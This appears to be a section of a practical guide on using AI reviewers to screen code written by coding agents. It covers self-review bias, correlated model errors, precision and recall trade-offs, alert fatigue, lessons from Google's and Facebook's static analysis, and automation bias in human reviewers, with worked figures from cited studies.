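If the AI reviewer had found 71.9% of both the half of the bugs that people caught and the half they missed, people and the AI reviewer together would have found about 86% of the bugs. They found roughly four fewer bugs in 100 because they tend to miss the same ones.

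The combined figure depends on how carefully people review once the AI reviewer is in place. The AI reviewer alone finds 71.9 of the 100 bugs, and people add the 10.2 (50 × 20.4%) that they caught and it missed. But the people in these records reviewed without seeing the AI reviewer's findings, and the estimate assumes that they would be just as careful if they had seen them. If they overlooked half of those 10.2 bugs because they trusted the AI reviewer, the combined figure would fall from 82.1% to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews changed where developers looked.

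People also did better than the AI reviewers on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.7) and worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability (0.59). This fits what human review comments usually concern, but the method probably exaggerates the difference. It identifies the problems people missed from later bug reports, which severe bugs almost always produce and maintainability problems seldom do. It still seems sensible to have the human reviewer focus on design and maintainability, where the screen is weakest.

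### When one model writes and reviews the code

In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot pull requests that received an AI review. When the same model writes and reviews code, it might rate its own work too favorably, or it might miss a mistake because it still lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its code reviewer are built on the same model. In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. The gap could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, or that people took less care with code they had not written. OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to favor precision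 over recall, so the lack of comments on the other 64% is weak evidence that those changes were sound.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With less computation, it found a smaller share of the known bugs, and the drop was steeper for model-written code than for human-written code. This suggests that a team should not cut the reviewer's computation where agents write most of the code. The researchers conclude that the reviewer has so far remained similarly effective on both kinds of code. However, their test set contained only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. If both generations of the reviewer miss the same kinds of bugs, the test would not have included them.

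#### Leniency towards its own code

Whether a model favours its own code depends partly on the context in which it sees the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write software patches and rate their correctness. When a model saw its patch in a new conversation, its ratings ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn of the same conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. The failing patches failed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so many may have been fairly easy to recognise, unlike the ones that Shen and colleagues used.

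Starting the review in a fresh session is a remedy that takes almost no extra effort, but it may not help much in every setting. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found only a small improvement, which was not statistically significant.

Some apparent favouritism is really a preference for a certain style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short programming problems without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution included an explanation of what the code does, Claude chose that one in 84% of cases. The preference largely disappeared when the researchers removed such surface features. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4 slightly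 overrated its own code, while the other reliable judges did not overrate theirs in particular. A general bias towards tidy, well-explained code would still be a problem for a screen, because coding agents produce a lot of such code.

#### Shared blind spots

Reddy and colleagues found that a model's errors in writing code were only loosely connected to its errors in reviewing it. After the Python conversions, each model judged whether its new version behaved like the old one. In 83 of the 262 cases where the behaviour had changed, the model said that it had not. Several models never made this mistake, and one made it every time. That model sometimes correctly stated that the two versions of Python handle division differently, then said the results would be the same. The models were mostly small or old by current standards, and a model could avoid all such mistakes by rejecting everything,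 so a team has to test the reviewer it intends to use.

A different model used as the reviewer may still miss the same mistakes. In the same experiment, the models tended to fail on the same programs, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. These were mistakes in writing code rather than reviewing it, but other research suggests that the pattern is broad. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Both papers draw on general question-answering, not code review.

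In experiments on code, the reviewer's ability has mattered at least as much as its independence. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then revise each other's work or their own. The reviewer could not run the code and wrote the final version itself.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
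|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, so self-review can help. As an independent reviewer of Claude's solutions, it made them worse, repairing 3 and breaking 13. Claude was the stronger author on these problems. A weaker reviewer can do serious damage if it is allowed to rewrite the code, and would do less if it could only comment.

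Two other experiments gave conflicting results on whether mixing models helps. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing. Song is the sole author and had to exclude part of the data because its origin was uncertain.

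Yang and colleagues combined three reviews into one and compared the result with a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol. On bugs that had escaped human review, recall in the first five findings rose from 49.0% to 53.6% with three reviews by the same model, and to 52.8% with reviews by three different models. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as one review. Instructing the single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised recall to 54.0% for slightly less money, though the same instruction hardly helped Opus 5. A second AI reviewer is therefore probably not the first check to add. Better tests or a missing type checker may catch more of the problems that existing checks miss. If the team still wants another model, it should check which one a product uses, since two products with different names can use the same model.

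A team can settle the question for its own code by applying CRBugBench's method on a small scale. The online shop could take 40 bugs that it fixed last year, find the changes that introduced them, and run its current screen on those changes with the later history removed. If the screen misses 15 of the bugs, the shop could run each candidate check on all the changes and count how many of those 15 it finds and how many wrong findings it adds.

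## Limiting false positives and alert fatigue

A screen that catches more real defects usually also raises more false alarms, which someone has to read. How readily it should raise an alarm depends on how common defects are, how much harm each one does, and how developers behave after reading many useless warnings.

### Why precision falls when the code improves

In the running example, 100 of the week's 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and the screen flags 70 of them. Suppose it also flags 10% of the 900 clean changes. This share is its *false-alarm rate*, and it adds 90 wrong findings:

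precision = 70 ÷ (70 + 90) = 44%

Now suppose the coding agents improve, so that only 30 changes a week are defective. The screen still flags 70% of the defective changes, which is 21, and 10% of the 970 clean ones, which is 97:

precision = 21 ÷ (21 + 97) = 18%

More than four in five warnings are now wrong, although the screen itself has not changed. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

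precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When defects are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more wrong findings than right ones, because most changes are clean. A repair loop makes defects rarer, as better agents do. Another check after the loop may have a precision below 18%, because the 30 remaining defects are ones the loop already missed.

A screen's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, depends on how many of the changes are defective, so a team cannot assume that a published precision figure will hold for its own code. A screen that catches 70% of defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would have a precision of 88% on a test set in which half the changes were defective. If only 100 of 1,000 changes were defective, the same screen would flag 70 of them along with 90 clean changes, so 56% of its findings would be wrong. A claim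 of "10% false positives" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that 10% of clean changes are flagged or that 10% of findings are wrong. For only 10% of findings to be wrong, the screen could flag no more than about 8 of the 900 clean changes, or about 2 of 970 if the code improved and only 30 changes were defective.

### When a finding is worth showing

For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues weigh what a finding is likely to save against what it is likely to cost:

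value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) and P(wrong) are the chances that the finding is right or wrong. The saving is the harm the bug would have done if nobody had caught it. Checking the finding takes developers effort either way, and a false alarm can do further damage, for example by prompting a needless edit. The finding is worth showing if the total is above zero.

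Suppose a real bug caught in time saves 60 minutes, each finding takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If *p* is the chance that a finding is correct, the break-even point is where:

60*p* − 10 − 15 × (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 25 ÷ 75 = 1/3

The screen's findings save more time than they take up when its precision is above one third. At its precision of 44%, the net saving is 1,250 minutes a week, whereas at 18% there is a net loss of 1,375 minutes.

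The team could also make the screen stricter about what it flags. Suppose the strict setting catches 50 of the 100 defects but flags only 18 clean changes. The table compares the two settings, assuming that each setting's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same when there are fewer defects.

| Setting | Defective changes | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Net minutes if a bug costs 60 | Net minutes if a bug costs 600 |
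|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 1,250 | 39,050 |
| Strict | 100 | 50 | 18 | 74% | 2,050 | 29,050 |
| Loose | 30 | 21 | 97 | 18% | −1,375 | 9,965 |
| Strict | 30 | 15 | 19 | 44% | 275 | 8,375 |

With 100 defective changes, the strict setting is better when a missed bug loses the team an hour, and the loose one is better when it loses ten. In the one-hour case, at least a third of findings must be real for the team to break even. The loose setting's average precision is 44%, but only 20 of the 92 findings it adds are real (22%), so these extra findings lose time even though the full set saves it. The two settings are equally good when a missed bug loses 100 minutes. If only 30 changes are defective, that figure rises to 335 minutes, so a team should probably tighten its screen as its agents improve, unless the remaining bugs would lose it much more time.

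These numbers are invented, and a real team would find the saving particularly hard to estimate. Checking time also varies. Trębacz said in a talk that she had more than once thought a comment on her code was wrong, and realized it was right only after investigating for an hour. If checking a finding takes as long as dealing with the bug would have, the finding saves no time even when it is correct. A correct finding can also be worth less than nothing if it is trivial. The OpenAI researchers give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

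### How false alarms change people's behaviour

The formula treats each finding separately, but a false alarm also affects how developers treat later findings. If most of the findings they have checked were useless, it is reasonable for them to spend less time on each new one or skip some, and they may then dismiss a real bug just as quickly. They notice right away when a false alarm wastes their time, but they rarely find out that they dismissed a real bug, because it may not cause trouble for months, and by then nobody may connect it with the warning.

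The loose screen's advantage on time-consuming bugs depends on developers checking what it flags. If they skipped more than about a quarter of its findings at random, but still checked everything from the strict screen, the strict screen would be better even for bugs that take up 600 minutes.

Research on alarms distinguishes between *compliance* (acting when the alarm sounds) and *reliance* (not checking for yourself when it is silent). In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students to see whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed problems reduce only reliance, as one might expect. Dixon and colleagues published the work in *Human Factors* in 2007.

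The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

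Students with the alarm that gave false warnings took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm. They also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students who had no alarm. Students with the alarm that missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

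False alarms also reduced reliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students in that group kept the ball on target less well than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole system as unreliable. Not every later experiment found the same pattern, and in some, misses also slightly reduced compliance. The setting was also very different from code review, since the students made decisions in seconds, the faulty alarms were wrong in 40% of trials, and failures were much more common than serious defects usually are in code.

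Reducing false positives helps against alert fatigue but may make automation bias worse. Human reviewers find defects the screen missed by checking changes it did not flag, and a precise screen could discourage them from doing so. In the example, the loose screen does not flag 840 changes, 30 of which are defective (3.6%). The strict screen does not flag 932, and 50 of those are defective (5.4%). The lack of a warning from the strict screen is therefore weaker evidence that a change is sound, yet developers who have learned to believe its warnings may be more likely to trust the changes it does not flag. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz said in her talk that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the automated reviewer for verification.

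### What Google and Facebook learned from static analysis

Large companies had to deal with useless warnings long before language models reviewed code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) introduced many readers to the term *effective false positive*, a finding on which developers take no positive action. The term includes correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but excludes incorrect warnings that still lead developers to change the code because the result is easier to read.

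Developers may report a correct warning as a false positive because its message is unclear. One of Google's checks warned developers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right every time. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers had used others. The team rewrote the message to say so, and the complaints stopped. Making the check stricter would have been a mistake, because the problem was the explanation.

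Google reached its current approach after three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of developers' routine. In 2006, it ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a separate web page, which few developers visited. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week going through the warnings. Of the 3,954 they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments during code review, but effective false positives made developers lose confidence in FindBugs. Developers could also choose which warnings to see, so people working on the same code saw different results. Google dropped this version in 2011.

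Google then set a different standard for each place a finding could appear, Sadowski and colleagues report. A check that stops code from compiling (being turned into a runnable program) must produce no effective false positives. Before turning such a check on, the team fixes every existing case in the codebase, so developers see only problems they have just introduced. Checks shown during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives, must be easy to understand and act on, and should matter for code quality. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, but the researchers say it seems to suit developers and matches limits at other companies.

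Google's survey of developers also shows the effect of the base rate. Developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. The researchers explain that testing and review have usually caught the important errors by then, so most of the remaining issues have done no visible harm.

Facebook, now Meta, found that the timing of reports can matter as much as their precision. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its analyser, Infer, overnight on all the code in its Android app. The team picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to a suitable developer. It believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false positives, but developers fixed almost none of the issues. When Infer instead commented on new changes during review, developers fixed over 70%, even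 though the analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers explained that an overnight report forced them to stop their current work and recall the details of other code, often code they had not written. During review, they were already thinking about the change. The comparison between overnight and review-time reports was not a controlled experiment, and problems in old code are probably less urgent than those in new code, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The advantage of reporting during review could also be smaller with coding agents, because a developer who delegated a change to an agent may have to learn the details from scratch when the finding arrives.

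### Choosing between precision and recall

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that many safeguards fail because they are so slow or noisy that people bypass them. A more precise screen may therefore prevent more bugs in practice, even with lower recall, because developers are less likely to switch it off. A company could make the screen compulsory, but it would be much harder to make people read each finding carefully.

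An AI reviewer's instructions strongly affect how many real bugs it finds and how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI's model found more real bugs but raised more false alarms when asked to share as many findings as possible than when asked for only the most critical and certain ones. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a preliminary study of two models, each used in two kinds of review agent. When an agent was asked to identify every hidden issue, its useful findings could be hard to pick out among the spurious ones.

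Giving an automated reviewer more context can help it catch more problems while raising fewer false alarms. An early version of OpenAI's reviewer saw only the changed lines, and it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving the model access to the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further. A team whose reviewer raises too many false alarms should therefore check whether it has enough context before telling it to report less.

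High recall makes more sense when missing a defect would do a lot of harm. In the example, if a missed bug takes up 600 minutes, a finding is worth showing even when it is only 4% likely to be right (25 ÷ 615). *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* applies this reasoning to security and privacy problems, for which the company tolerated more false positives than for other kinds of bug. Developers also said they valued reports of concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. They fixed only about half of these reports, but such errors are hard to track down by other means.

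The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on who has to deal with them. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated checks grade its attempts and nobody has to read the results, so Trębacz and colleagues let these checks be over-sensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which reduces guesswork about what the code's author intended. A repair loop is somewhat similar because an agent reads the findings, but false alarms may still cause needless edits. The same reviewer could reasonably use a setting that allows more false alarms inside the loop and a stricter one for comments that people see.

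Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, routed each type of alarm according to its reliability. The most reliable alarms went straight to the author of the change as comments. Less certain ones went to a security engineer on duty, who could block the change and help to fix it. The rest went onto a list for specialists to examine after the change had joined the codebase. Only about a third of the alarm types ran at review time, but they stopped 211 severe problems in six months, compared with 122 found by analysing the whole codebase. Developers or security staff acted on about 80% of the reported problems. This arrangement preserves recall without burdening every developer, but it requires specialists with time to examine the uncertain alarms, which may reach them only after the code is in use.

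### What developers of AI reviewers report

The figures below come from companies reporting on their own AI reviewers, not from independent evaluations. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built a system in which a coordinating model combines the findings of up to seven specialised AI reviewers. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in 30 days produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare says it deliberately kept the number of findings low. Its first attempt had produced many vague suggestions, such as adding error handling to functions that already had it.

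Cloudflare's system can block a change, but engineers can override the block with a comment, which they did on 0.6% of pull requests. This low rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of precision, because developers can ignore a minor finding without overriding anything. According to the company's breakdown, more than half of the findings were suggestions, the lowest severity level. The breakdown adds up to 145,207 findings, about 14,000 fewer than the stated total. The company also says its security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table gives 8.6% for the code-quality reviewer.

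*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes an older and much smaller trial at the telecommunications company, in which nine experienced developers used an AI reviewer for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. Four said unsatisfactory reviews merely explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually wrong. The tool used small models from the Llama 2 generation, which are far weaker than current ones.

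| Developer | Self-reported result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive | What people who did not react thought |
| Cloudflare (2026) | 1.2 findings per review; overrides on 0.6% of pull requests | How many findings were correct |
| Ericsson (2025) | 4 of 9 developers said the tool saved time | How many findings were correct, and whether a current model would do better |

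Independent evidence is less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* examined closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the feedback counted as signal rather than noise. All but a few of the products studied scored below 60% for signal. The projects were public and may have used the products' default settings, whereas OpenAI and Cloudflare had adjusted their reviewers to their own needs.

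Developers at the company Newman and colleagues surveyed said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Checking findings may have taken up some of the time saved, or the busiest developers may have been the most likely to use AI review.

### Reducing the noise

Showing only the few highest-ranked findings is an easy way to save readers' time. In CRBugBench, a limit of three would have hidden roughly one correct finding in nine and halved the average list from Claude Opus 5. But a limit doesn't help when a clean change has a single false alarm. In the running example, the screen reports at most one finding per change, so all 90 false alarms would still appear. To remove those, the screen needs a minimum level of confidence and severity below which it reports nothing.

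Cloudflare's coordinating model merges findings that two reviewers both reported, drops speculative findings and nitpicks, and checks uncertain findings against the source code. When a developer revises a change, the system also considers earlier discussions. If the developer has said they won't fix a problem, the system treats it as closed unless it has become materially worse. This should prevent the repeated comments that annoyed developers at Beko, but one mistaken dismissal can also hide a real bug permanently.

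#### Running the code

An AI reviewer can also test a possible bug before reporting it. If a customer might be able to use a discount code twice, the reviewer can write a short test that tries it and check whether the shop grants the second discount. Testing removes some wrong findings and makes the rest quicker to check. If a failing test cuts the checking time from 10 minutes to 2, the break-even precision in the example falls from 33% to 23%.

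A test that appears to demonstrate a bug can mislead, for example by calling an internal function with a value that no customer could send to it. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, instructs its AI validator to guard against this. Even with a working demonstration, the validator must establish that the faulty code can be reached and that it really misbehaves before confirming a finding. If it can't build a demonstration, it may not reject the finding for that reason alone, but must give it a low confidence rating.

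*PROBE*'s caution about rejecting findings is sensible, because many are hard to test. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that uses past security patches to search for vulnerabilities in other code. Its final stage examined 2,125 findings and rejected 1,099 as not bugs or not exploitable. For another 382, the code suggested that an attacker might reach the fault, but there was no evidence from running the program. Discarding those would have made the results more precise but risked losing real vulnerabilities. In a separate post about its security work, Cloudflare writes that AI scanners and AI-generated code have made it harder to decide which bugs are real, which are exploitable and which need fixing now.

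#### Rules for each project

Many wrong findings occur because the reviewer lacks information about the project. The shop's pricing module might reject negative amounts before any other code sees them, so a warning about a missing check elsewhere would be useless. Cloudflare's teams can put such facts in an instruction file that the AI reviewers read. The company says it gained the most from telling the reviewers what not to report. For example, it tells its security reviewer to ignore problems in code that the change does not affect and theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated writing down a project's unwritten knowledge for AI tools among the more helpful things an organisation could do.

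These rules need maintenance. If the shop later moves the check for negative amounts, the old instruction will hide real bugs. Cloudflare has a separate AI reviewer that warns developers when a major change may have made the instructions out of date. It also flags instruction files longer than 200 lines and empty advice such as "write clean code."

Broad exclusions need care. Cloudflare's reviewers skip generated files but not database migrations, which tools often mark as generated even though somebody needs to review them. They also skip dependency lock files, so another check has to look for dangerous dependencies there. Google lets projects, but not individual developers, choose their own checks, which avoids the inconsistency that harmed its use of FindBugs. By 2018, around 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of about 70 optional checks.

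#### Retiring noisy checks

Some checks produce too many useless findings whatever the team does. In Google's review tool, clicking "Not useful" on a finding sends a report to the team responsible for the check. If these clicks exceed 10% of the number of requests to fix the problem, Google disables the check until its owners improve it. In 2018, reviewers asked for fixes more than 5,000 times a day, and the tool received about 250 "Not useful" clicks. Most checks were probably well below the limit, although people may ignore a finding without clicking anything.

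A smaller team would have to wait longer before judging a check, because even if only 5% of its findings were useless in the long run, the first ten would have about a 9% chance of including two or more useless ones. The limit should also depend on what the check looks for. A security check that is right only one time in five falls well short of Google's standard, but at 600 minutes per bug it still saves far more time than it takes. The shop could keep it on and send its findings to the one developer who knows the payment code well. It should turn off a style check with the same precision.

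## Showing findings without narrowing the reviewer's attention

After a team decides how readily its screen should report problems, it has to decide when and in what form to show reviewers the findings. A list of findings draws reviewers' attention to particular lines, but the worst defect may be elsewhere.

### An experiment with supplied reviews

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested what happens when people start from an automated review. Their 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews of 12 small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 defects in the programs, which were 75 to 528 lines long. Most of the defects, such as duplicated logic, made the code harder to maintain. The rest, such as using base 8 instead of base 16 to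 convert hexadecimal numbers, made it behave wrongly.

The study had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers started without a supplied review, as in ordinary code review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, reword or delete its comments and add more. In the third, the supplied review named every planted defect. To simulate a much better tool, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that it was automated.

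| Result | No supplied review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
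| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept most of what GPT-4 gave them. The averages in the table give 81%, but the paper reports 89%, possibly because it averages the percentages for individual reviews. The final reviews were longer, at 28 sentences compared with 16 for reviews written from scratch, so the code's author would have had more to read.

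The additional issues were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, other problems people found unaided averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other findings averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed the hexadecimal error, which the complete review described as critical.

Supplied reviews did not save time either. Reviewers who had them took longer on average, but this may be chance, since the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Still, reading and checking comments takes time even when every comment is correct. Reviewers' confidence did not change significantly, perhaps because a list of problems does little to help them understand the program.

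### Why the person and the tool did not add up

On average, GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted defects. If developers had read the code as carefully as they did without help, and if their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, together they would have found:

combined recall = 50% + 50% × 42% = 71%

Reviewers who were given GPT-4's findings found 50% of the defects. If they kept all of GPT-4's correct findings, which covered 42% of the defects, they added only 8 percentage points themselves. That is about 14% of the defects GPT-4 had missed (8 ÷ 58), whereas people working alone found half of all the defects. The comparison is rough because it mixes a median with a mean, but the gap is large.

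Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied comments biased the reviewers, who concentrated on the lines those comments mentioned. The result could also be explained by GPT-4 naming only defects that people would have found anyway. The combined figure would then be 50% even if everyone read the code as carefully as before.

The line counts support the researchers' explanation, though not decisively. Together, the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 23% fewer distinct lines than those written from scratch. For the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments reported three such issues. But reviewers who keep the same supplied comments will comment on the same lines. The researchers recorded where people commented, which is only an indirect sign of where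 they looked.

Reviewers who were given a review kept searching for issues themselves. Those given the complete review added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7, about two of which were planted defects, so the two groups found a similar number of other problems.

The experiment was also small. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a planted defect almost unchanged, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. A developer who finds 50% of the defects alone could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with GPT-4's help. The true range is probably wider, because most developers contributed several reviews and the statistical model doesn't account for which reviews came from the same person.

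If supplied comments do make reviewers converge, a team that assigns two people to an important change gets less from the second reviewer. Both start from the same list, so the second is less likely to catch problems the first missed.

### What carries over to stronger AI reviewers

GPT-4 found fewer of the planted defects than people did, so a developer who relied only on its comments would have done worse than one who ignored them. Models no longer usually find fewer defects than people, and in the running example the screen catches more than an unaided person does.

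Narrowed attention then affects only the defects that the screen misses. If the reviewer catches half of the remaining 30, 15 escape, but about 26 escape if the reviewer catches only 14%, the rough figure from the experiment. Since that figure ignores overlap, 26 is probably too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues' estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of bugs is optimistic because it assumes no loss of attention.

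The complete review is the closest the experiment came to a strong AI reviewer, but it left no planted defects for people to find and contained no wrong findings. It therefore can't show how people work with a tool that is usually right but misses a few serious problems. Participants also used it for only one session, and a reviewer might well do less independent checking after several months of accurate findings. Each program contained four planted defects on average, so people who kept searching were likely to find something, which is seldom true when most changes are clean.

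The problem could be worse for agent-written changes than it was in the experiment, where developers reviewed small, self-contained programs that they could read from beginning to end. In an established product, a 50-line change can break something in a file that the reviewer never opens, and in CRBugBench fewer than half of the public bugs were visible in the changed lines. Review comments are usually attached to the changed lines, so a reviewer who moves from one comment to the next has little reason to look elsewhere. Experiments on small programs can't measure how often this happens.

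### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong finding because the tool reported it, or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Psychologists call these errors of commission and errors of omission.

Suppose the AI reviewer warns that the shop's discount form does not reject negative amounts, although the pricing module already does. A reviewer who accepts the warning and asks the agent to add a second check makes an error of commission, which leaves the same rule in two places. Now suppose the AI reviewer comments on two confusing variable names but misses that the code wrongly lets customers combine the new discount with the seasonal sale. A reviewer who has the names changed and then approves the feature makes an error of omission.

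The experiment provides more evidence about omissions than about the comments reviewers kept. Tufano and colleagues did not count how many of GPT-4's comments were wrong, so the large share that reviewers kept could reflect either good judgement or undue trust. Keeping a harmless comment also has almost no downside for a reviewer. The downside would be greater in a team where a coding agent acts on every comment the reviewer keeps.

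Passing tests can also lead reviewers to miss bugs. In the experiment in *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), some developers said they had missed a bug because they assumed the tests covered every unusual case. A row of green ticks at the top of a pull request may have the same effect, even when the screen reports no findings.

People can also rely on a tool too little and dismiss a correct finding. Instructions such as "be sceptical of the AI reviewer" may lead reviewers to accept fewer wrong findings, but they also make reviewers more likely to dismiss correct ones. Such instructions also don't show a reviewer where the tool has missed a problem.

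### When a comment works as a reminder

Spadini and colleagues expected that a visible comment about one bug would distract reviewers from others. They asked 85 developers to each review one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then recorded which developers found the other two bugs.

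In one of the changes, the comment pointed out that the program fails if a function receives a missing value. Reviewers seldom check for this because they assume the calling code has already done so. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In the other change, the comment concerned an error in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for anyway. Of the 22 developers who saw that comment, 10 found the matching bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who did not see it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

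Neither comment significantly reduced the share of developers who found the unrelated bug. In the missing-value experiment, 14 of 21 developers (67%) found it with the comment and 14 of 17 (82%) found it without, but the groups were too small to rule out a real decline. The researchers nonetheless interpret existing comments as helpful reminders and see no reason to stop reviewers from seeing each other's comments.

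This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4's reviews, but the situations were different. Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers one comment about a real bug and asked them to look only for correctness problems. GPT-4 supplied about nine comments, many of them minor, on all aspects of the code. Nine comments can look like a finished review, but a reviewer who sees only one can easily tell that much of the change is still unexamined. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has varied the number of comments.

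A team can still use the reminder effect by having findings describe the general problem as well as the faulty line, which gives the reviewer something to search for elsewhere. For example, "This function fails if the basket is missing; other functions in this change may have the same problem" is more useful for this than "add a check on line 40". Such wording would also help when a finding is incomplete, like the one in Wynter's experiment that named only one of four broken calls.

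### Showing findings after a first reading

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers see the automated review only after they have inspected the code themselves. The tool's comments then can't influence the reviewer's search, and the tool can still add what the reviewer missed. If the reviewer's misses and the tool's were independent, this order would produce the 71% calculated above. However, they inferred this recommendation from their results, because none of their three conditions used this order.

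A review tool could make reviewers read the code first by hiding the screen's comments until they have submitted a first set of comments or marked every file as read. The second condition is easier to get around, since a hurried reviewer can mark files as read without reading them.

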